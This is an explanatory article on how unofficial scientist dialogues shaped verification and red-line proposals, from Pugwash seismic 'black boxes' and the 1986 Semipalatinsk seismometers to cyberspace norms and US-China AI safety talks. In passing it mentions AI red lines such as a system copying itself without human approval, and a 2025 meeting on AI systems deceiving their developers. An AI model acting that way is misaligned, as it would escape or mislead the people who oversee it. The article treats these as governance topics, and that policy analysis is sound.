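# Unofficial scientist dialogues as sources of AI verification and red-line proposals

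## What unofficial dialogues are and how their ideas reach governments

Unofficial scientist dialogues are meetings where researchers, former officials and policy experts from rival states discuss a shared danger without authority to speak for their governments. The best-known early series, the Pugwash Conferences, began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms. Since 2023, Chinese and Western experts have held similar meetings on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Participants have proposed that states register large training runs (the computations that produce AI models from data), forbid certain behaviour in any AI system, build checks into AI chips and plan together for emergencies.

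Organisers of these meetings think they can produce workable ideas that officials would have trouble raising. Sceptics can reply that the ideas are too vague to adopt or arrive years before any government wants them. Seven cases can help test these claims. Three have a known official outcome: the monitoring of nuclear tests, norms for cyberspace, and human control of nuclear weapons. The other four concern AI governance, where much is still undecided.

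### The three tracks

Diplomats sort talks by how official they are. Track I talks are official talks between governments. In Track II talks, no participant is authorized to speak for a government. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials take part in a private capacity, alongside people from outside government.

*International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), uses an older definition of Track II as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that might help resolve a conflict. Participants may keep links to their governments as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones, because Beijing probably has more influence over its universities and companies. Soviet scientists at Pugwash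 were in much the same position. An American listener may wonder whether a Chinese professor's remark reflects official thinking, and the professor may also be less free to speak.

Washington and Beijing held their first Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, trace the talks to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco the year before. The American envoys raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese envoys complained of US restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames mismatched delegations: the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. At about the same time, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for a Track II dialogue on AI, which DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand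 for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described as the deeper exchange. The basic case for unofficial talks is that an organiser can pick people who want to discuss the same subject, whereas in official talks each government picks its own delegation.

### From private discussion to negotiation

An idea that starts in such a meeting usually has five stages to go through: private discussion, a joint text, a briefing of officials, an official position, and negotiation. It can skip some of them. For instance, a government may write a proposal into its own law without negotiating over it with its rival.

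Guest and colleagues say private discussion works best when participants analyse a problem together instead of bargaining. They advise organisers to put technical questions on the agenda, because these more often have a right answer that participants can look for together. They also suggest splitting a deadlocked group into smaller ones and recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

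A joint text lets people outside the dialogue read about the conversation, and it can be useful even if it contains no new ideas. Each side may hold back from safety measures because it believes the other would not reciprocate, and a published text can weaken that belief by showing that experts in both countries are worried. Some texts also make recommendations. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry spent four days discussing semiconductors, AI and mobile networks off the record, and then agreed on recommendations. They also discussed how the two governments could communicate more.

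Somebody then has to take the text to officials, and it is not obvious which ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine US agencies and offices that could contribute on frontier AI, none of them clearly responsible for evaluating models or for risk-reduction talks with China. Responsibility is similarly unclear among China's ministries. Officials may also be wary of whoever brings the text. President Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges, and Guest and colleagues warn that officials today could take a dialogue for an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy.

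Turning a briefing into an official position means persuading people who have seen many talks fail. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026), Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former US officials with experience of US-China dialogues and six people active in Track II work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups found cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey can't settle much, because it had only thirteen respondents and Kimmel found them through professional contacts and referrals. But it suggests that people inside the dialogues may overestimate how likely governments are to adopt their proposals.

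Whether governments negotiate over an idea depends partly on matters unrelated to its merits, so a good proposal may have to wait. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States. The official channel on AI went quiet for two years after May 2024, until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. A speaker in a July 2026 discussion at Brookings called the wider political relationship one of the core headwinds for any such effort, whatever experts achieve among themselves.

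### The Geneva talks of 2023

Two meetings in Geneva show how much outsiders can learn about the path from unofficial dialogues to governments. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts, including some from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. They became public only in January 2024, when the *Financial Times* reported them, citing several people with knowledge of the talks. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* also covered the meetings, and the latter added that governments knew of the talks.

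Private discussion clearly took place, and officials had at least some knowledge of it. It is much harder to tell whether the participants wrote anything down together, and secrecy rules out the public effect that a joint text can have. The last two stages are not visible. Biden and Xi agreed to official AI talks in November 2023, a month after the second meeting, and their envoys met the following May in the same city as that meeting. The dates alone don't show that the unofficial meetings led to the official talks, and Keaten and Chan's account of how the official talks began starts with the two presidents.

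### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, work far more openly, publishing both their statements and the signatories' names. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Funding matters because Pugwash lost credibility in the United States over donations from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought biased towards communism.

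IDAIS held four meetings between October 2023 and July 2025. The first, at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023, came just before the British government's AI Safety Summit and produced a general call for coordinated action. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on a set of red lines and, on the second day, presented them to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice in September 2024, they discussed how to keep anyone from crossing those lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), and presented their answers to policymakers, including former Irish president Mary Robinson. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers and ended with more visits to Chinese officials and executives. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but it is unclear whether it took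 place or what it issued if it did.

From Beijing onwards, the first three stages take only a few days, as experts talk, sign a statement and hand it to people in or near government. The labels don't quite fit this format, since an assistant chief executive of a Singaporean government authority signed the Venice statement.

IDAIS is one of many such dialogues. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, of twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review also gives a total of a dozen discussions since 2023, though that includes Track 1.5. An earlier count, from May 2024, was eight. These totals are best treated as rough, because they depend heavily on whether a series with four meetings counts once or four times.

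### Verification and red lines

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. A promise needs verification when the parties distrust each other and could gain by cheating. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer with the intent of giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A rule is easier to verify if it depends on something an outsider can observe, such as a tremor in the ground or the number of chips in a building. Even then, the parties need an instrument or inspector they both trust, and each will want to know what else the inspector might see.

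A red line is an outcome or behaviour that no AI system may be allowed to produce. One example from the Beijing meeting is a system copying itself without human approval. Communications of the ACM describes red lines as hard constraints on what AI agents can do, unlike rules that weigh a system's risks against its benefits. Red lines appeal to rivals because they can agree on a few things nobody wants while disagreeing about nearly everything else. They are difficult to word, however, because two governments may both oppose "loss of control" and still have different events in mind. Even when a red line is precise, each side needs verification to learn whether the other has crossed it. The Shanghai participants combined the two ideas when they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines".

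### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each of the seven cases.

1. **Could officials have raised the idea themselves?** If a government could have put the proposal forward at no cost, the dialogue added little, however sound the proposal was. Officials may lack the technical knowledge, since much of it sits in companies and universities. Or the sender may spoil the message. Kimmel thinks that Beijing may read American proposals for declaring computing power as a covert way to contain China's rise. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) quotes, objects to frameworks that the United States defines alone. A text with Chinese and Western authors is less open to that complaint. A dialogue can also carry a trial balloon, an idea that someone floats to see how the other side reacts and that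 its real sponsor can disown.

2. **Did the text say who must do what, and what would count as a breach?** "States should cooperate on safety" gives an official nothing to draft from. A duty on a named kind of actor, with a threshold and a deadline, does. Vagueness has its uses, though, as it is often the price of getting everyone to sign.

3. **Did a working method of checking exist?** Here the date matters. A method that engineers had built and tried when the participants wrote their text is worth more to a negotiator than one they hoped to see within ten years.

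4. **What did governments do, and what shows that the dialogue contributed?** Adoption means that a government used the proposal in a law, a treaty, an official statement or a working procedure. Polite interest at a briefing doesn't qualify. And adoption alone doesn't show that the dialogue had any part in it.

### Why credit is hard to assign

The second half of that last question is the hardest in the subject to answer. One reason is privacy, which is partly deliberate. Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House rule because people speak more freely under it and because a useful proposal may escape controversy if nobody knows who made it. They also advise organisers to let participants shape the results, so that everyone feels like a co-author. Both pieces of advice seem sensible, but following them well removes much of the evidence a historian would want.

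Most of what outsiders learn about these dialogues comes from people with a stake in them. IDAIS itself reports that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing statement. DefenseScoop's preview of the Thailand meeting came from participants. Heide, who co-founded the organisation behind IDAIS, also co-wrote the handbook that calls such dialogues a promising way to reduce AI risk, and the handbook has the same date as the first IDAIS meeting. These accounts may still be true, but people who give up their time for a dialogue have good reason to see its influence in later events. Think tanks have the same incentive. When a White House order of October 2023 required some companies to disclose training runs, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) correctly noted that a recent Carnegie piece had recommended this, though others had recommended it too.

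The third difficulty is that most of these ideas were circulating before the meetings took them up. In 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested that dialogues might discuss the licensing of large training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of computing clusters, a plan they took largely from papers already in print. Red lines have since spread well beyond scientists' meetings. According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named them among four priorities for AI governance in July 2026, by which time he could have encountered the idea in many places.

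The effects of even official talks are disputed. Concordia AI's newsletter credits the Geneva talks of May 2024 with producing the two countries' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons later that year, while the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 analysis finds that the talks brought no meaningful progress. If informed observers can disagree this much about a meeting between governments, claims about the influence of an unofficial one need caution. The best evidence would be an official's testimony or a government document showing that the idea came through the dialogue. Distinctive wording or an unusual number that reappears in an official text is weaker but still useful evidence. The weakest evidence is that a government acted soon after a meeting, though it is often the only evidence available for AI.

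## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests: the 1962 sealed stations and the 1986 scientists' network

In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a letter of 28 September, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked the US president whether he had noticed a suggestion from a Pugwash conference three weeks earlier for a network of sealed, automatic seismic stations. The letter is a rare chance for outsiders to read what a head of government made of an unofficial dialogue. The two leaders argued over the suggestion into the following year and never agreed. In 1986 a private American group put seismometers near the main Soviet test site, and by 1990 the two governments had signed rules for measuring each other's explosions. There is clearer evidence that scientists reached the top of government with the failed 1962 proposal than with the 1986 network.

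### Telling a test from an earthquake

Other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion in the open air from the radioactive debris it scatters. A deep underground explosion may release none, so they must detect the tremor and then identify it, which means working out whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so seismologists can in principle tell them apart by comparing the first movement at stations on every side. But the first movement from a small event is often too faint to read a few thousand kilometres away, and small earthquakes are common.

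Governments first gave the problem to official experts. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to sponsor a technical conference, which met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. US negotiators then proposed a network of 180 control stations. They soon regretted it, according to Time, because a small nuclear explosion beneath a mesa in Nevada proved far harder to detect than they had supposed. For months, Soviet negotiators refused to listen to the new evidence. Physics Today recounts that by 1959 the experts were interpreting the data along national lines, with the American scientists stressing what a monitoring system would miss.

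The American remedy was on-site inspection. If the seismographs left an event unexplained, a team would fly low over the site, search the ground for radioactive debris and drill if necessary. Soviet leaders saw a risk of espionage. Bevard (1962) reported in The Harvard Crimson that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist on a panel about the 1962 Pugwash conference in Britain, explained this concern by saying that the Russians regarded secrecy as compensation for the larger number of American missiles. A country with fewer missiles has more to lose if a visitor finds out where they are. The same inspection could therefore harm the Soviet Union much more than the United States, even if nobody meant to cheat.

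### The black boxes

The tenth Pugwash conference, held in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, was an unpromising place to solve this problem. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who attended, complained in *Pugwash 1962* (1962) about three or four hundred people sitting in rows in a lecture hall, and called the conference "inevitably a total failure" as a way for Western and Soviet scientists to understand each other. He much preferred the small meeting in Cambridge a few weeks earlier, apart from its last day. The Soviet participants there had wanted an agreed statement from each working group, which they said they would circulate at a high level in their government, and Dyson thought the resulting argument over wording was a waste of time. Khrushchev's letter suggests that Soviet delegates did have readers at that level.

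In London, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing automatic stations to record tremors on the territory of the nuclear powers. The Federation of American Scientists (1962) summarised the plan in its newsletter. The stations would be unmanned and hold sealed equipment, soon known as black boxes. An international authority would receive the boxes from time to time, check them and analyse the records. The signatories argued that with enough of this data, the authority would need to request "very few on-site inspections".

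Under the plan, stations inside an earthquake zone would help seismologists recognise more tremors as natural, leaving fewer suspicious ones to inspect on site. The stations would also stand at fixed sites that the host had approved, so foreigners would need to see less of the country. They had to be sealed because the host could otherwise tamper with evidence of its own tests.

American officials worked out what such a station might contain only after the two governments had taken up the idea. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, a record of talks in New York in January 1963, includes the American outline. Each station would measure ground motion in three directions with two sets of seismometers, one for short-period waves and one for long-period waves. It would have its own timing and calibration and could store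 two or three months of data for couriers to collect. Some seismometers might go into deep holes to escape surface noise. Within the United States, the Americans suggested placing most of the automatic stations beside existing manned ones, to validate the data that the manned stations sent abroad. The Soviet delegation had just handed over a list of 73 permanent Soviet stations and offered to share data from some or all of them, and sealed stations nearby could have been used to check that data for tampering.

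The Federation of American Scientists reported that US officials foresaw difficulties in installing the system and making it tamper-proof. Joseph Godber, a British minister, told Parliament on 19 December 1962 that the stations could help with both detection and identification but could not identify every event, so some inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). American negotiators had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to international control posts and inspectors, but in London Soviet scientists now endorsed them as a way to make inspections rare.

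### What the two leaders did with the idea

Khrushchev liked the plan because it would provide "mechanical control without men". In his September letter he offered to allow two or three automatic stations on Soviet territory, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and others near the borders of the nuclear states. He credited the suggestion to the British scientists Sir Edward Bullard and Sir William Penney, and noted with pleasure that prominent Americans at the conference had approved it. He reasoned that the governments could move quickly because the scientists already agreed.

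Kennedy discussed the letter with his advisers the next day. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* records him objecting to an "unpoliced moratorium" on underground tests, which Khrushchev wanted while talks continued. Llewellyn Thompson, until recently the ambassador in Moscow, wondered whether the automatic stations might change that. In his reply that October, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy agreed that the Pugwash suggestions deserved intensive development, but he wanted many more than two or three stations and a modest number of inspections.

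After the Cuban missile crisis Khrushchev wrote again, on 19 December. He now accepted two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil and named locations for three stations. This was a real change, since the Soviet draft treaty of November 1961 had contained no on-site inspections at all. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, a reply dated 28 December 1962, welcomed the principle and rejected the numbers. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections might be enough. According to Kennedy, Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The positions over time were roughly these:

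| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspections, before late 1962 | 12 to 20 | up to 3 from 1959, then none in the 1961 draft |
| Yearly inspections, December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Yearly inspections, later in 1963 | 7 | no more than 3 |
| Automatic stations on Soviet territory | more than 3, with no figure given | 3 |

The figure seven comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, whose unnamed writer also put the earlier American demand at ten to twelve. Kennedy's account of his government's position seems more reliable for the first row.

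The dispute over the stations was easier to narrow than the dispute over inspections. Kennedy objected that the three proposed stations lay outside the most active earthquake zones and so would identify few earthquakes. He asked for several stations around Kamchatka and Tashkent, and suggested that others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed inside the Soviet Union. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three proposed stations. Nine days later, in New York, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, said the differences over location had shrunk.

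But a Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, also asked Foster there how much each station would reduce the demand for inspections. Foster doubted that any exact relation existed and said that political judgments were involved. The scheme's weakest point was probably that the scientists had proposed substituting stations for inspections without a ratio that both governments accepted. The Soviet side could therefore present three stations as enough while the Americans treated them as a useful start.

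Taking foreigners out of the stations also made the remaining inspections more intrusive. With fewer instruments near a tremor, seismologists locate it less accurately, and inspectors have more ground to search. In 1961, when the American plan included 19 internationally manned stations in the Soviet Union, the proposed search area was 200 or 500 square kilometres. By January 1963 the Americans thought 700 to 800 square kilometres more likely, or a circle about 15 kilometres in radius. Foster also complained that a quota of three would force the United States to save one inspection until nearly the end of each year, leaving two for the rest of the year.

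The two leaders disagreed about whose idea the boxes were. By December Khrushchev was calling them a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy replied that he had heard of them as a Soviet proposal discussed with some American scientists, although in October he had credited Bullard and Penney. He added that the American signatories had spoken as individuals, had not consulted responsible officials, and included no seismologists. Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general of Pugwash, wrote to the New York Times that month to correct Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, on the same subject. Rotblat called it "a straightforward matter of checking records", according to the Bertrand Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635*. Each leader had a reason to prefer his own version, because accepting a Western plan would be a concession by Khrushchev, while a Soviet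 plan would leave Kennedy free to bargain.

Kennedy's reply also points to a drawback of the London statement. Khrushchev had mistaken the signatures of prominent Americans for evidence of where their government was heading. This was a natural mistake to make in Moscow, since a Soviet scientist would have been unlikely to sign such a text without some official approval.

Negotiators ended the dispute by leaving out underground tests. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could monitor the others with its own instruments. Kennedy had offered such a treaty in October 1962, when Khrushchev was still insisting on a moratorium on underground tests. The treaty provided for neither black boxes nor inspectors, and underground testing continued.

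### Private seismometers beside the Soviet test site

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for sixteen years. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, records that the administration also rejected a complete ban, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify one. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined.

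On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group based in New York, signed an agreement in Moscow with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American scientists would run three seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and their Soviet colleagues would get matching stations around the American site in Nevada. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) dates the first station to 9 July 1986, six weeks after the signing. The American team came from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado, and its members would stay at the site in rotating pairs. The plan was to run the stations for a year and then decide whether to continue.

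The three stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. In the autumn of 1986, the NRDC was preparing to lower more sensitive instruments into boreholes 300 feet deep, away from wind and other surface noise (NRDC 1986). It expected them to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site, far smaller than monitoring the 150-kiloton limit required. The scientists wanted to show that a country could not hide even very small tests if all tests were banned.

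At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. Jonathan Berger, one of the project's leaders, told the Los Angeles Times that he was pleased with the data anyway (*Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*, 1986). Earthquakes and ordinary ground noise were enough to start learning how seismic waves travelled through the region. The Soviet government had not decided whether the instruments could keep running if testing resumed. Thomas Cochran, who had started the talks for NRDC, thought Soviet officials might not want precise measurements of their explosions (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet counterparts set off three large chemical explosions near the site, which let them test the stations against known sources.

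The American half of the exchange went less smoothly. Soviet seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 to help choose sites for monitoring equipment in a large triangle around the Nevada test site, one of them in Railroad Valley. US officials would not let them visit the sites because, according to an October report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), they did not represent the Soviet government. That same unofficial status had made their partnership with NRDC possible.

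### Why a legal test could look like a violation

The Reagan administration's accusations depended on estimating the size of an explosion from the tremor it caused. Seismologists measure the tremor by its body-wave magnitude *m*, calculated from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. They relate *m* to the yield *Y*, in kilotons, by fitting a line to data from explosions of known size. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a small change in magnitude means a large change in yield.

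The line is different in different places. For Semipalatinsk, Ringdal and colleagues published this relation in 1992:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

For explosions in hard, wet rock at the Nevada site, Murphy had published another in 1981:

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Suppose Soviet engineers explode exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst in Washington who knows only the Nevada formula would calculate the logarithm of the yield as (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, which corresponds to about 467 kilotons. The analyst would then report a legal test as one at about three times the limit.

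By the same formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.68, and an explosion of only 44 kilotons at Semipalatinsk has the same magnitude. A Soviet test would therefore have had to stay below a third of the permitted yield to look legal to that analyst.

Evernden and Marsh (1987) called this effect magnitude bias and attributed it to geological differences in the crust and upper mantle. The mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the older, colder rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through. The United States had declassified enough of its own yields to fit a line relating magnitude to yield for Nevada, but Soviet yields were secret. American agencies did allow for some bias, so the dispute was over how much to subtract. The analyst in the example subtracts nothing. At Semipalatinsk, an error of just 0.1 in magnitude changes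 the estimated yield by 36 per cent.

Local stations helped with part of this problem. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, earlier regional records of the area had come from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed tectonically active country to get there. The records therefore mixed the properties of the test site with those of everything in between. Instruments in Kazakhstan let seismologists study the rock around the site directly, but they could not supply the missing constant on their own. That required at least one Soviet nuclear explosion whose yield the Americans had measured themselves or had reason to trust. Outsiders got a fuller check only when Russia announced yields in the early 1990s. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) used those yields to test a newer relation.

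### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocols

The two governments opened formal negotiations on testing in November 1987 and agreed to try out their methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans preferred to measure yield with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield without any assumption about the mantle. Seismologists could then compare that yield with the magnitude recorded abroad.

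The protocols that Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in June 1990 gave each country the right to use these methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side could make measurements with cables at the other's test site and record the explosion at three designated seismic stations in the other's country. Both governments ratified the treaty that year, and it took effect in December.

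Foreign experts could now visit a Soviet test site, something Khrushchev's negotiators had fought to limit to two or three times a year. But NRDC had wanted to show that a complete ban was verifiable, whereas the protocols were designed to check compliance with a limit that left testing legal. A cable can measure only a test that the host has announced, so it is of little use for detecting secret tests. Seismology became central again with the later complete ban, whose monitoring drew on decades of work by the Group of Scientific Experts, an official body in Geneva.

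### Scientists or Gorbachev?

Matthew Evangelista makes the best-known case that the scientists influenced policy in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of contacts between Western and Soviet activists and experts. He argues that these networks gave Soviet reformers ideas and arguments, and that the centralised Soviet system magnified their effect. Outsiders had few ways to reach decision-makers, but if they persuaded the leader, the rest of the state had to follow. On nuclear testing, he credits scientists with encouraging Gorbachev to extend the moratorium and accept foreign monitoring. Amramina and Pilipenko, in a Russian history of the NRDC project, go further, writing that it showed both governments that mutual monitoring worked, showed that the allegations of Soviet violations were mistaken, and got stalled negotiations moving.

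The opposing view is that the scientists were useful to a policy Gorbachev had already chosen. No American could have put a seismometer in Kazakhstan without permission, and *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) records the Soviet leadership's decision to give it. On 9 July 1986, the day the first station went up, the leaders endorsed the scientists' agreement and told the foreign ministry to inform the American side. They were acting on a memo of 25 June whose signatories included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov and a senior KGB officer. Gorbachev had already stopped testing and needed to answer the charge that he couldn't be trusted to maintain the halt. Von Hippel, who took part in such exchanges, finds that they became more significant after Gorbachev emerged, which suggests that the leader made the difference.

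Gorbachev chose openness, but the scientists seem to have determined the form it took in 1986. The Academy signed in May and the formal decision came six weeks later, so the leaders were approving a specific project that scientists had already designed. They could have shown openness in many other ways. It's hard to believe, though, that Leonid Brezhnev's government would have approved the same text.

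The stations' influence on American policy is much less certain. In *It's Encouraging*, the Los Angeles Times noted that Moscow approved the expedition shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification, but the timing is only weak evidence of influence. The Reagan administration wanted to measure tests more accurately against the 150-kiloton limit, favoured a different technique and opposed the ban NRDC was promoting. The stations probably made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never admit foreign instruments, but showing that they changed American policy would require evidence from inside the administration.

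### The four questions

Officials could have proposed the sealed "black box" stations themselves, and American officials partly had. But they could not easily have produced a proposal signed by both Soviet and American scientists, which allowed Khrushchev to accept a form of monitoring without giving in to an American demand. The case for an unofficial channel was stronger in 1986. The US government did not want a test ban, so it had no wish to help show that one could be verified. Soviet officials therefore needed a private American partner for the experiment.

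The London plan specified the type of equipment, its location, and who would read the records, which is more detail than most joint statements give. But "very few" inspections could mean two or ten, and the negotiations failed over that number. The NRDC agreement was specific about its stations because the signatories had to build them. It didn't define a breach, since it was a research project and the 150-kiloton limit already existed.

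The two episodes differ most in their method of checking. Seismometers were familiar instruments in 1962, but American officials doubted that an unattended station could be secured against tampering by its host country, and no station could identify every tremor. The 1986 team had equipment running within weeks and demonstrated detection and access, but measuring large yields still required the governments' own experiment two years later.

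Governments adopted the black boxes as a negotiating position, but no treaty followed from them. Khrushchev's letter is about as strong as evidence of a dialogue's contribution can be. The Soviet leadership also adopted the NRDC project, in a document that names the scientists' agreement. The 1990 protocols are the largest official result in either episode. The scientists plausibly contributed to them, but the evidence is mostly the order of events and the accounts of people who admired the scientists.

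## Norms for cyberspace from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

Between 2017 and 2019 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials, engineers and academics, wrote eight norms (standards of behaviour without legal force) for governments and companies. The best known is that everyone should leave the internet's basic infrastructure alone, and parts of its wording reappear in a French-led declaration, a European law and United Nations reports. The commission had no instruments, unlike the seismologists of 1986, but governments were using its wording a year after it published its first norm.

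### Who convened it, and how it worked

The commission grew out of a series of government conferences on cyberspace. In 2015 a Dutch think tank, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), ran a preparatory session for the conference in The Hague. The commission's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), traces much of the conference's declaration to that session. HCSS then brought together the first funders: Microsoft, the Dutch foreign ministry and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet standards. The EastWest Institute in New York helped run the secretariat, and the Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders, was patron of the launch in February 2017. The French foreign ministry and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also became partners, and Switzerland, Estonia and Japan were among the sponsors.

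Sources differ on whether the commission was unofficial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called it "official-sounding" but noted that it met outside any official international organisation. One commissioner wrote in *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) that the Dutch government had originally convened it. It counts as Track II because its members did not negotiate for their governments, but only loosely, because few of them came from rival states. Of the 28 commissioners, nine were American, two were Chinese and one was Russian.

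Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister, chaired the commission at first. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India, co-chaired it at the end. Its members included former diplomats and people who had built or run parts of the internet. The founders wanted this mixture because they thought arms control experts had done good work on cyber norms, but without enough advice from the engineers and companies whose networks the norms covered.

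The commission met alongside other organizations' conferences, including a hackers' convention in Las Vegas and a meeting of domain-name managers in Kobe. It commissioned more than 20 studies and invited public comments. It wrote the norms before the principles behind them and published the norms in stages. The norm on the internet's core came out in New Delhi in November 2017, one on elections in Bratislava in May 2018, and the rest in Singapore that November. Unlike the scientists behind the sealed seismic stations, who had five days in London, the commission had almost three years and could hear objections to one text before it finished the next.

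### The public core

The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and one wrong announcement can spread far beyond the network that made it. In 2008, Pakistan tried to block YouTube at home and caused disruption around the world. Networks also share the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address. In 2016, someone used a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices, to knock the domain-name company Dyn offline, which disrupted traffic in the United States and parts of Europe. *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* (2021) gives both examples. Its author, the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders, had proposed protecting these shared systems, the internet's "public core", in 2015.

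The commission had to decide what else belonged to the core. A working group asked experts to score types of infrastructure from zero, for no special protection, to ten, for essential. Every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01, as the commission reported in *Global Commission Proposes Definition of the Public Core of the Internet*, so the survey gave it little reason to leave anything out. It settled on four elements:

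- the routing and forwarding of packets;
- the systems of names and numbers;
- the cryptographic mechanisms, such as certificates, that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website;
- the physical media that carry the traffic, such as undersea cables.

Some of this isn't equipment. The Internet Society's *Reflections from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace* gives the example of the state of the global routing table, the shared record of which paths lead where. By 2019 the commission had added software and data centres to its definition, and its list of protected items included password managers. It suggested that the definition might grow further.

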